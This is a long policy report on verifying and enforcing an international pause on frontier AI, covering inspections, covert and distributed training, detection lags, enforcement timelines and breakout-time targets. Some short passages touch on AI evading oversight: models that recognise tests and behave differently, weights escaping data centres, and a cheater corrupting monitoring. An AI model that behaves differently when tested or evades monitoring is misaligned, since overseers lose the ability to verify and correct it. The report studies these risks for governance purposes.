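Several of the finding's limitations suggest that inspectors could detect forbidden work more easily than it implies. Barnett counted only experiments in published papers, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models. The compute used for new advances has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, a typical advance in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, far above the draft's registration and reporting thresholds.

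But that trend comes from companies with plenty of chips. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller tests, stop failing experiments sooner and look for ideas that work with little compute. Rules that make large-scale research visible would then push researchers towards work that inspectors can't see.

### Auditors, interviews and missing researchers

Under the draft, a company such as OpenAI could keep selling access to its existing models but would have to stop developing better ones. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the riskiest companies to check this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Auditors could read plans, attend meetings and compare what staff do with what the company sells. Scher also suggests software that reviews all of a company's code, and regular signed statements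 from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way. The statements are easy to collect, but Scher thinks they would not work against a highly competent cheater.

Inspectors could also test a company's models over time. If the rules hold compute and methods constant, a sudden improvement suggests a violation. The tests require access to the models, and some models now recognise tests and may behave differently in them. A result could therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

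There are few enough leading researchers that the authorities could interview them and track where they work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the money to build a leading model. Governments have watched over scientists before, using incentives as well as threats. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills.

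Interviews work much better against large groups. Suppose that inspectors interview everyone in a secret project once a year, and that each interview has a 20% chance of exposing it. If the interviews are independent, the formula used earlier for nuclear inspections gives these average lags:

| People who know | Chance of exposure per year | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4½ years |
| 3 | 49% | 19 months |
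| 10 | 89% | 7 months |
| 50 | Over 99% | 6 months |

The figures are invented, and colleagues who rehearse a story together would stay hidden longer than the table suggests. But the table does show how replacing people with AI helps a cheater. A project that needs three researchers with many AI assistants, instead of 50 researchers, would stay hidden about three times as long.

### When AI does the research

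Nobody can interview or follow a model that does research, and its owner can copy it at will. Once research is automated, a covert project still needs chips, along with the weights of a good enough model, but it no longer needs experts.

At declared sites, inspectors would have to check what the models are doing. Scher proposes software that scans users' requests and the models' answers and sends suspected AI research to a human reviewer. AI companies already scan their traffic for other forbidden uses, so also scanning for AI research would be a small change. It is much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the scan covers everything and that nobody has disguised the work.

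The authorities could instead allow only approved models that can't do AI research. Developers might remove the relevant training data or train the model to refuse, but Scher considers these methods unreliable, and nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. Constantly monitoring an AI does, however, raise fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person.

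In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously help much with building superintelligence, so the main task was to check for new training. METR found in October 2026 that AI had probably helped Anthropic's models improve twice as fast, which suggests that this view is out of date. An agreement signed now would probably have to monitor inference from the start, which is the kind of monitoring governments are least ready to do.

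### Training spread over many small sites

Developers usually train large models on chips in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need less communication. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over the internet, using computers on several continents. Those models are still small, but if such methods keep improving, large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

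The MIRI draft forbids linking small unregistered clusters for training and restricts research that would make this easier. Violations could be hard to detect because each small site might look innocent by itself. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft did not deal with this well enough. The study behind it, Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), recommends tracking chips, examining financial records, encouraging whistleblowers and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed.

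MIRI has adopted the memory limit, so a cluster now counts as large if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates from a simulation that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model in this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. The simulation extends published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so the estimate is uncertain.

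Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to set up and maintain them. If it employed a thousand people, and each had the same one in 10,000 chance of revealing the secret each month as in the earlier example, the chance of exposure would pass 50% after about seven months. Buying the chips would add to the risk. MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. That seems right for training a leading model with present methods, but if algorithms improved, the network would need fewer sites and be easier to hide.

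### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Governments may refuse the closest monitoring because it would expose their secrets. Daley cites the 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also act as spies. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. The MIRI draft would allow up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites in each country every year, with access within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed.

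Inspectors can count missile silos without learning much else, but this is harder at data centres, because one building may be used to serve customers, train commercial models and do intelligence work. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. The inspected government also has to consider what a rival could infer from the same records years later with better AI.

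Daley thinks fear of spying can start a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rivals less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better detection technology can make this worse, because tools that can detect violations can also expose secrets. Each restriction a government wins probably lengthens the detection lag.

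Monitoring could even shorten an inspecting country's breakout time. Under the MIRI draft, the technical agency can demand copies of models in training and must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. These models would be weak, because the draft caps training at a low level. Under an agreement with a higher ceiling, such as Plan A, the same rule would give each government the other's model weights, which a covert project would most want to steal.

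Daley recommends designing the monitoring so that it reveals compliance and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected party check what the inspectors collected and kept. The sealed records described above are an attempt at this. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but have not yet shown they can do so across a whole system under attack by a state. Daley wants governments and companies to start joint tests before they take fixed positions. The scientists who developed monitoring for the nuclear test ban spent two decades on similar work, and there is likely to be less time for AI.

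## From noticing a violation to stopping it

In January 1961, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a nuclear test ban, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection – What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Most technical effort was going into seismographs and inspections, and Iklé thought this neglected half the problem. He argued that a government tempted to cheat cares less about being found out than about how the other parties will respond. If it expects only protests, good detection won't deter it. He also warned that democratic leaders might play down the evidence, since acknowledging a violation means admitting that their policy failed and asking voters to pay for a response.

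The fourth premise is that the other parties can stop a violation in the time that remains. They must first confirm the evidence, because a finding strong enough to justify an inspection may be too weak to justify an attack. They must then decide what to do, often with allies who disagree. Once they act, the action also takes time to work.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how quickly a government can move from detecting a threat to stopping it. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites on 14 October 1962, and President Kennedy heard about them on the 16th. He and about fifteen advisers considered an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on the 22nd, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles on the 28th. Confirming the sites took two days, and deciding and acting took six days each. Other cases may take longer, because the photographs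 were unusually clear and the missiles were ninety miles from Florida.

### The timetable in the Iran deal

Agreements usually respond slowly to a suspected violation, because each stage gives the accused party a chance to answer. Under the 2015 Iran deal, if inspectors asked to enter an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two sides had 14 days to reach agreement. A commission of the parties then had seven days to decide, by a vote of five of its eight members if necessary, and Iran had three days to comply. Inspectors could therefore wait up to 24 days for access.

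Critics said that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. This was less of a danger than it sounds for work with uranium. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but the IAEA still found particles of enriched uranium there. An AI project leaves no such residue, and its operator can delete the records in minutes. In 24 days, a site with 100,000 H100e running at full theoretical speed could also do about 200 times as much computation as the MIRI draft allows for a training run.

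Sanctions had a separate timetable. A party that complained of a serious breach had to give the commission 15 days, then foreign ministers or an advisory board another 15, then the commission five more. If the party was still unsatisfied, it could notify the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. The process took 65 days if nobody agreed to an extension.

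A permanent member of the council can normally veto sanctions, but in the last step it could veto only the resolution that would have prevented them, so Russia could not protect Iran by voting no. The MIRI draft keeps the ordinary veto.

### How long governments have taken

The 24 days for access and 65 for sanctions fit easily inside a one-year breakout time, but enforcement took years. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. They then waited more than five years to go to the Security Council, mainly because a complaint there would have ended the deal they were trying to save. They went in August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

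Other cases look similar.

| Violation | Convincing evidence | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's secret reactor | Spring 2007 | Israel bombed it, September 2007 | 5 months |
| Iran's secret enrichment | 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years |
| A Russian missile that broke a 1987 treaty | 2014 | The United States left the treaty, 2019 | 5 years |
| A Soviet radar that broke a 1972 treaty | 1983 | The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, 1989 | 6 years |
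| Iran's breaches of the 2015 deal | 2019 | UN sanctions returned, September 2025 | 6 years |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 1993 | First UN sanctions, October 2006 | 13 years |

The table slightly understates the response, because it leaves out other things governments did in the meantime. For example, a 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, but the sanctions came only after its first nuclear test. Syria and the Soviet radar are the only cases in which the response removed what was forbidden, and the Soviet Union itself decided to remove the radar.

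Governments mostly knew what was happening but had other interests, such as keeping an agreement alive or avoiding a war, so weak evidence explains little of this delay. The AI Futures Project expects similar trouble under Plan A. In several of the failures it imagines, the monitoring works but the people in charge find reasons to dismiss the warning.

A five-year response would still stop the fourteen-year covert project in Plan A's story if monitors noticed it within the first nine years. It would be too slow to stop a project that needs only two years. The premise therefore holds only if governments respond much faster than they usually have, or if breakout time is very long.

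### What could stop an AI project

The proposed responses to a violation of an AI pause differ greatly in speed. The times below are rough judgements and leave out the time needed to decide.

| Response | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Months to years | The project may already have what it needs |
| Cutting off new chips | Years, as old chips wear out | Same |
| Switching chips off remotely | Minutes to days | Works only on chips with the mechanism |
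| Sabotage | Hours, after months or years of preparation | The victim repairs the damage |
| Destroying data centres | Hours to days | Risk of war, and copied weights survive |

Sanctions work mainly by deterring violations. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. That would let them decide faster how to respond, but losing some trade probably won't stop a government that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent lead.

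Sabotage is faster, but its effects seldom last. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to damage Iran's centrifuges. It broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 at Natanz around the end of 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. Attackers could similarly corrupt a training run or shut down a data centre's cooling. Each attack reveals a weakness that the defenders can fix, so a saboteur may get only a few chances.

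Bombing would do more damage, but one simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute found that even extensive attacks would delay a determined country by only about one to five years. Destroying up to 90% of a country's chips had little effect by itself, because a fast-growing industry adds more chips each year than the year before. Attacks on chip factories lengthened the delay, especially early on. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no strategy caused a delay of more than three years.

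The attacker would also have to hit several dozen targets on the territory of another nuclear power. The victim could then recover much of the lost time by giving most of its surviving chips to its leading company.

That simulation assumes a race, not a pause. Under a pause, the parties would already control the chip supply, so a strike would probably gain more time because the violator would find it harder to replace what it lost. In both cases, the knowledge of how to build the model would survive.

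### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could hold countries back without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, so they will stop it by force. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the means as cyberattacks on data centres and possibly physical strikes on chips and power supplies.

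The argument depends on AI projects being easier to attack than to defend, since data centres are large, expensive and slow to replace. If every power knows that its project would be attacked, none can gain by racing, and all have a reason to negotiate. The three also recommend that governments keep the standoff stable by telling one another which steps they would take and in what order, building data centres far from cities, and giving rivals some view of what happens inside the centres.

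Letting one party act alone, without a committee or a vote, is attractive in a pause agreement, but it also causes most of the difficulties.

Rivals may not see enough to know when to act. *5 Plan A Scenarios* notes that a nuclear explosion is a single event that others can easily detect and trace to its source, while AI research has no such moment. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a national superintelligence project would still be hard to hide, because its data centres would be easy to find and target and many researchers at American companies have family or other ties in rival countries. This is a convincing argument that rivals could detect a large project, but a less convincing one that they could tell how close it was to finishing, which they would need to know to time an attack. In the simulation, strikes achieve most early on, when few people would believe they were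 necessary.

The threat may also not be believable. China would have to attack the American mainland, and accept any retaliation, to prevent something that might not happen. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* answers that superintelligence could produce weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that no powerful state would accept such a disadvantage. A government that was sure of this might well take the risk. But to discount the threat, Iklé's violator only needs to think its rivals are unsure, and governments have often been unsure.

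The idea of striking data centres has at least entered the mainstream of defence policy. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report suggesting strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Critics widely called this reckless, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars, as when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

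The report also illustrates a weakness of MAIM as a way to enforce a pause. A country can use the same missiles to stop a rival's project and then continue its own.

### Plan A's threat to destroy compute

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let the US and China each disable or destroy the other's computing power. Each country would put its new data centres within the other's reach. American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from America. A government that detected a violation could stop sending the messages and bomb the data centres. Chip factories and robots would sit in special zones that the other side could also destroy.

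This arrangement resembles the return of sanctions under the Iran deal because the activity stops by default. A hesitant government could let it stop by staying silent, without launching anything. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the arrangement as a condition for letting compute grow.

The threat would have to work very fast. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson has compute growing about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one starting in 2033 would run 25 times faster than without the build-up, and one starting in 2040 about 600 times faster. A year of progress would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

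A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubted the last figure because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, extra chips don't shorten it. That seems right, and a single day is hard to believe. But even two weeks is only about as long as the Cuban missile crisis lasted, and the other responses in the historical table took between five months and thirteen years.

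Even if the monitors noticed at once, the cheater could try to delay the destruction. It might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism or have troops ready to fly in and defend its buildings. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, some of its sites would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's, so neither country could stop a European project without trusting the other to help.

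Davidson worries most about whether the honest party would go through with destroying the cheater's compute. If America cheated, China could destroy America's compute and lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation is useful because it keeps each side from attacking, but here it would keep China from punishing the violation.

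China would also come out of the exchange weaker. Plan A projects that the United States will have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%. Each would keep some chips in storage that the threat doesn't reach, and 80% of those would be American and 8% Chinese. Carrying out the threat would therefore cut China from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it. The factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, so both countries would lose most of their physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against carrying out the threat would be far greater.

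Both governments would have to keep believing, through changes of president and public mood, that a fast intelligence explosion was worse than all that. If either government spent a few days doubting this, it could be too late to act.

A critic debating the plan with the AI Futures Project objected that it has almost no steps between a disagreement and destruction. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until Xi agrees to one. The critic thought that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and asked whether the plan was "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A country that relied less on AI might also trigger the destruction to damage a rival, and an unstable leader might trigger it for no good reason.

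The project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and still thought the loose version of Plan A was much better than no deal. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the response would come in time. The critic answered that the lack of a procedure would itself discourage governments from signing.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that making data centres easy to destroy is itself dangerous. Nuclear powers can wait during a crisis because some of their weapons would survive an attack. The owner of vulnerable data centres has a reason to use them before losing them, and a rival has a reason to seize or destroy them first, perhaps in response to a false alarm.

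### Most alarms would be false

False alarms would be common even with good monitoring, because serious violations are rare. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 declared sites, one of which hides a serious violation in a given year. If a check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest sites, it will probably flag the violating site, but also about 20 honest ones. Any particular alarm would then have about a 4% chance of being real.

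The parties can check a site again. The table assumes that each further check takes two months, has the same error rates as the first and is independent of the others, and that a site is judged in violation only if it fails every check.

| Checks failed | Chance that the violation is real | Share of violations missed | Extra time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | None |
| 2 | 67% | 19% | 2 months |
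| 3 | 99% | 27% | 4 months |

Near-certainty takes four months to reach, and more than a quarter of real violations go undetected. In this report's first example, the nine-month margin left the parties enough time to wait. If automated research had already used up that margin, they would not have had time for even a second check. Real checks are also unlikely to be independent, since one bug or one successful deception could affect all three.

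How sure a government needs to be depends on what it is about to do. If C is the cost of acting against an innocent party and L is the loss that acting against a guilty one prevents, then acting makes sense when:

**chance that the alarm is real > C ÷ (C + L)**

If a wrongful air strike could start a nuclear war, C might be as large as L, which puts the threshold at 50%. Two failed checks would raise the probability of a violation to 67%, but few leaders would bomb a nuclear power on those odds. If the response is only to switch off one site's chips for a few days, C might be a thousandth of L. The threshold is then 0.1%, so a single alarm is enough to justify acting.

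This is a strong argument for a first step that does little harm and can be reversed, like the MIRI draft's rule that operators must switch off chips that the checks can't clear. Work at that site stops while the chips are off, so the investigation no longer uses up the margin. This doesn't work for a hidden site, because nobody but its operator can switch it off, so the other parties have to choose between waiting and doing something far more drastic.

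Parties will be tempted to save time by removing people from the decision. Davidson suggests, as a possible way to make Plan A's threat credible, that the parties could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would cut decision time to almost nothing, but it would also remove the kind of human check that worked in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more missiles. With the error rates above, an AI system that acted on the first alarm would hit an innocent site 22 times out of 23, so it would have to confirm the evidence as quickly as it struck.

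### Stopping the run before the copy

A fast response can also come too late, because someone may already have copied the model's weights. Daley doesn't count discovering a model at that point as a warning, and therefore wants chips to certify what they are computing during training, along with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes 100 days and the other parties get convincing evidence of it on day 40. A response that takes 30 days stops the run on day 70, before the model is finished. A response that takes 65 days, the Iran deal's timeline for restoring sanctions, takes effect on day 105, when the owner has already had the finished weights for five days.

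Slowing the copying of weights would help. In Plan A, the data centres have such slow outside connections that sending out a model's weights would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten, and guards search people for storage devices. These barriers are meant to keep the AIs from escaping, but they would also hinder an owner trying to save its model from an attack. They depend on reliable monitoring, however. Davidson describes a cheater that first corrupts the monitoring and then sends out weights and research findings throughout the intelligence explosion. It would lose its data centres when the other parties noticed, but would start the race to rebuild with the best model in the world.

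## Setting limits that leave enough time

Governments can make up for slow detection and slow responses by stopping AI development further from danger. An essay published online in September 2026 proposed an agreement based on this idea, modeled on the Iran deal. The agreement would set a capability ceiling from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI.

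Governments could freeze AI at its present level, ban only the models that are dangerous in themselves, or cap the number of chips anyone may own, but these simpler rules don't control breakout time. The essay argues that progress accelerates, so a model 80% of the way to being dangerous might harm nobody and still help a cheater build a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

The essay's end points are self-improving AI and help with biological attacks. Its author thought companies were only one or two years from self-improving AI, which would put the best existing models above the proposed ceiling. The author's instinct was therefore that companies should delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models.

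The authority running the agreement could also lower the ceiling later. Suppose the agreement allows Model 8, which is 20% more capable than Model 7, and somebody leaks a method that makes AI 20% more efficient. The authority would then consider ordering owners to delete Model 8 and return to Model 7. If somebody published the weights of a model above the ceiling, nobody could take them back, so the authority would instead reduce the number of chips each party may hold.

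### Why aim for more than a year

The essay argues for limits that give confidence in an actual breakout time of at least one year, so that slow institutions have time to react, though it admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. Because nobody can estimate breakout time well, it sets the target two or three times higher. On this view, an agreement that aims for three years and gets one is much better than one that aims for one year and gets four months.

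Both examples involve an error of a factor of three. Suppose that the true breakout time lies within a factor of three of the estimate, in either direction, 90% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a scale of ratios, then:

**chance that the true time is below t = N(ln(t ÷ estimate) ÷ 0.67)**

N is the standard normal distribution, and 0.67 is the spread that puts 90% of cases within a factor of three. The table gives the chance that the true breakout time is below one year, and the chance that it is below the 15 months that detection and response took in the earlier example.

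| Estimated breakout time | Chance it is under 12 months | Chance it is under 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 63% |
| 2 years | 15% | 24% |
| 3 years | 5% | 9% |
| 5 years | 1% | 2% |

The calculation supports the essay's reasoning and the choice of three years over two. It also shows that, to keep the chance of a shortfall at 5%, the estimate must equal the time the parties need multiplied by the error factor.

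A factor of three may be optimistic, however. The AI Futures Project's own figures for how fast a small covert project would work differ by a factor of at least ten. With errors that large, an estimate of three years would leave a 22% chance that breakout takes less than a year, and the parties would have to aim for ten years to reduce that chance to 5%. Estimates may also tend to be too long, since forecasters recently expected AI to speed up research much less than METR found it had. If estimates tend to be twice as long as they should be, a three-year estimate leaves a 27% chance of breakout in less than a year, even with errors of only a factor of three.

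### The chance of catching a cheater in time

Even if the breakout time is estimated accurately, it has to be long enough to give the monitors a good chance of discovering the project. The earlier example of ten software doublings gave breakout times of 54 months from the beginning and 13 months from the halfway point, or 30 months from the beginning if progress accelerated more sharply. The next table assumes that the response takes six months, so the monitors must discover the project at least six months before it finishes.

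| Breakout time | 1% monthly chance of detection | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 7% | 19% | 52% |
| 24 months | 17% | 42% | 85% |
| 30 months | 21% | 52% | 92% |
| 36 months | 26% | 60% | 96% |
| 54 months | 38% | 77% | 99% |

A target breakout time of two to three years works well if monitors have about a 10% chance of finding a project each month. If the monthly chance is 3%, which is already above the rough figure from the four secret nuclear projects, monitors would catch only about half of projects in time. Catching 90% would take a breakout time of nearly seven years. Better detection reduces the breakout time needed. With a 30-month breakout time, doubling the monthly chance from 3% to 6% helps as much as lengthening the breakout time to 54 months.

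A faster response helps most when breakout time is short. If the parties needed two months to respond instead of six, their chance of stopping the 13-month project would rise from 19% to 28%, but their chance of stopping the 30-month project would rise only from 52% to 57%. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, recommends preparing such a response in advance. It calls the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous projects an "Off Switch", which governments could build before they agree on when to use it.

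A government might decide not to cheat even if it would probably succeed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Each country values a pause that holds at 2.5, a secret advance that the other fails to answer in time at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. A cheater who is caught ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

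At that point 68% of attempts would still succeed, so the agreement depends on nobody trying. Gan chose the values for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. If a successful secret advance were worth 10, which is closer to how some governments might see superintelligence, the chance of getting caught would have to be 83%. With a 3% monthly chance of detection and a six-month response, that requires a breakout time of more than five years.

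### Five ways to lengthen breakout time

An agreement can lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips, setting a lower ceiling, deleting existing weights, restricting research or ending chip production. Companies lose least from a lower ceiling before anyone has built a model above it, because they give up only a product they don't yet have. Once such a model exists, lowering the ceiling means deleting its weights, so the table groups these two measures.

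| Means | Against an open break | Against a hidden project | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer legal chips | Slows research and training | Little effect, though fewer chips exist to hide | Less use of permitted AI |
| Lower ceiling, deleted weights | Adds 6 to 8 months at present | Adds years, unless the cheater kept a copy | Loss of the best models |
| Restricting research | Little effect at first | Cuts off outside help | Less scientific freedom |
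| Ending chip production | Adds a decade or more if existing chips also go | Broken chips can't be replaced | Disruption well beyond AI |

**Fewer chips.** How much breakout time a cut in chips adds depends on the exponent that links compute to research speed, which is uncertain. To double the breakout time of a party that uses all its declared chips, an agreement would have to cut them to about two-fifths of their number at the AI Futures Project's central exponent of 0.78, a quarter at 0.5 and a tenth at 0.3. The September essay treats chips and the ceiling as interchangeable. In its hypothetical example, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as allowing only the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

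The cut must apply to the chips themselves. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), companies have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months. A government that closed its data centres but stored the chips would therefore add only about four to 12 months to its breakout time.

An early start would also leave fewer chips to hide. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If tracing missed 1.5% of them, the share Astral Codex Ten reports for Plan A, 300,000 H100e would escape, a tenth as many as would escape in 2029 in that scenario. American records may already be missing more than that because of smuggling.

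Davidson leans towards this approach. In his critique of Plan A for Forethought, he suggests banning the construction of new data centres and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software, mainly because this choice is easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be too dangerous, governments could bring more chips online, though it would take time. If they had allowed a huge build-up and then found that they couldn't police it, they would have to destroy very valuable factories and data centres, which they would be very reluctant to do.

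The drawback is that software progress may lead to smaller models that reason in a form people can't read, and these are probably less safe than larger models that reason in readable text. Better software also leaks to covert projects. Davidson would limit the leaks with tighter security and with methods that run well only on the legal projects' own type of chip. He doesn't think anyone knows yet which approach is safer.

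**Deleting weights.** Nobody can delete every copy of a model whose weights are public, so an agreement can't set its capability limit below the strongest open-weight model. The September essay puts open-weight models six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If companies are one to two years from self-improving AI, deleting every model stronger than the best open-weight one would give a party that cheated openly a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months. That might not reach even the lower end of the essay's target, so the agreement would need to cut chips as well.

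The same six to eight months would be a much longer delay for a hidden project, because a project with few chips works slowly. At a sixth of the industry's speed, it would need an extra three to four years. But this assumes that the cheater deleted its copy. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a coin, and no inspector can prove that no such drive exists. Deletion therefore protects less against a government that planned to cheat from the start than against thieves or parties that decide to cheat later.

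Returning to the open-weight level would also erase most or all of the American lead over China. Finke puts that lead at about seven months, almost the same as the gap between closed and open-weight models. China would lose little, so the United States might demand something in return, such as a smaller Chinese share of the permitted chips.

Published weights set a floor on available capability, and that floor can only rise. To keep the option of a lower ceiling, an agreement therefore has to ban the publication of stronger weights from its first day, even for models that seem harmless at the time.

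MIRI's researchers favour restricting research, even though Scher and colleagues describe it as normally a bad idea. Governments could see from slow, steady progress that their limits were becoming too loose, but a single discovery on the scale of the transformer could deliver about two years' worth of ordinary progress with almost no warning.

In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Halving the rate at which the rival learns from the leader raises this to 14.9 months, and slowing its own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The added delays are modest because the rival still progresses from both sources. Learning from the leader makes up about 81% of the rival's initial progress in the model, a share Gan inferred from assumed figures, not measurements.

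Such limits would require large sacrifices for a gain that is hard to verify. Researchers would lose the freedom to work on and discuss a large part of their field, and governments would gain surveillance powers they could misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it.

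**Ending chip production.** The most drastic option is to remove the chip factories and, over time, the chips. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a 2026 blog post, argues that this is feasible because most of the critical steps take place in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. Governments would buy out the companies and pay owners to hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. They would also monitor the people who know how to build such factories, a far smaller group than mass surveillance would cover.

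The post argues that consumers would give up little except AI, since phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. That seems too optimistic, because the most advanced factories also make the processors for those devices, and replacements would have to use older designs. Supporters of the idea also expect a large stock market crash. The AI Futures Project thinks dismantling may be as good as Plan A or better, though a small covert project would then face rivals with no strong AI of their own.

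Dismantling lengthens breakout time more than any of the other options, because even a government that openly broke the agreement would first need years of visible construction. It becomes less useful the longer governments wait, because as chips spread and open-weight models improve, the chips that governments fail to collect can do more.

For an agreement signed soon, a cap on chips combined with limits on research looks like the best option. The cap guards against a party openly breaking the agreement, and the research limits guard against a hidden project. Unlike deletion, neither requires proof that something no longer exists, although research limits are far harder to check than a cap on chips.

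### How the margin drifts

Limits that leave enough time in the first year may not do so in the fifth. Better methods help a hidden project, and failing chips hurt it. If hidden chips last five years on average and nobody can replace them, and methods once made AI three times as efficient each year, then:

**effective hidden compute after t years = starting compute × 3^(s × t) × e^(−t ÷ 5)**

Here s is the speed of algorithmic progress under the agreement as a share of its old speed. The table assumes that the hidden project can use every improvement and sets the starting compute to 1.

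| Speed of algorithmic progress | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A tenth of the old speed | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A fifth | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Half | 5.7 | 33 |
| Unchanged | 89 | 8,000 |

The two effects cancel out when progress runs at about 18% of its old speed. The cheater gains over time if progress is faster than that, and the honest parties gain if it is slower. Critics of Plan A doubt that regulators could slow progress by more than half, and at half speed the hidden chips would be nearly six times as useful after five years. The break-even point is rough because nobody has good figures for how long AI chips last. A cheater could also avoid wearing out its chips by leaving them switched off for years until it was ready to start.

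Banned algorithms can also accumulate. Plan A requires companies to publish even the algorithms that a joint authority bans, and Davidson warns that a party breaking the deal could adopt them all almost at once.

Breakout time also shrinks if an agreement lets the number of legal chips grow. Gan's model assumes that total compute doubles every six months while both countries obey the pause. A rival that needs 12 months to catch up at the start would need 8.6 months after a year of perfect compliance and 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must therefore rise from 3.2% a month to 6.7%, which makes monitoring more expensive.

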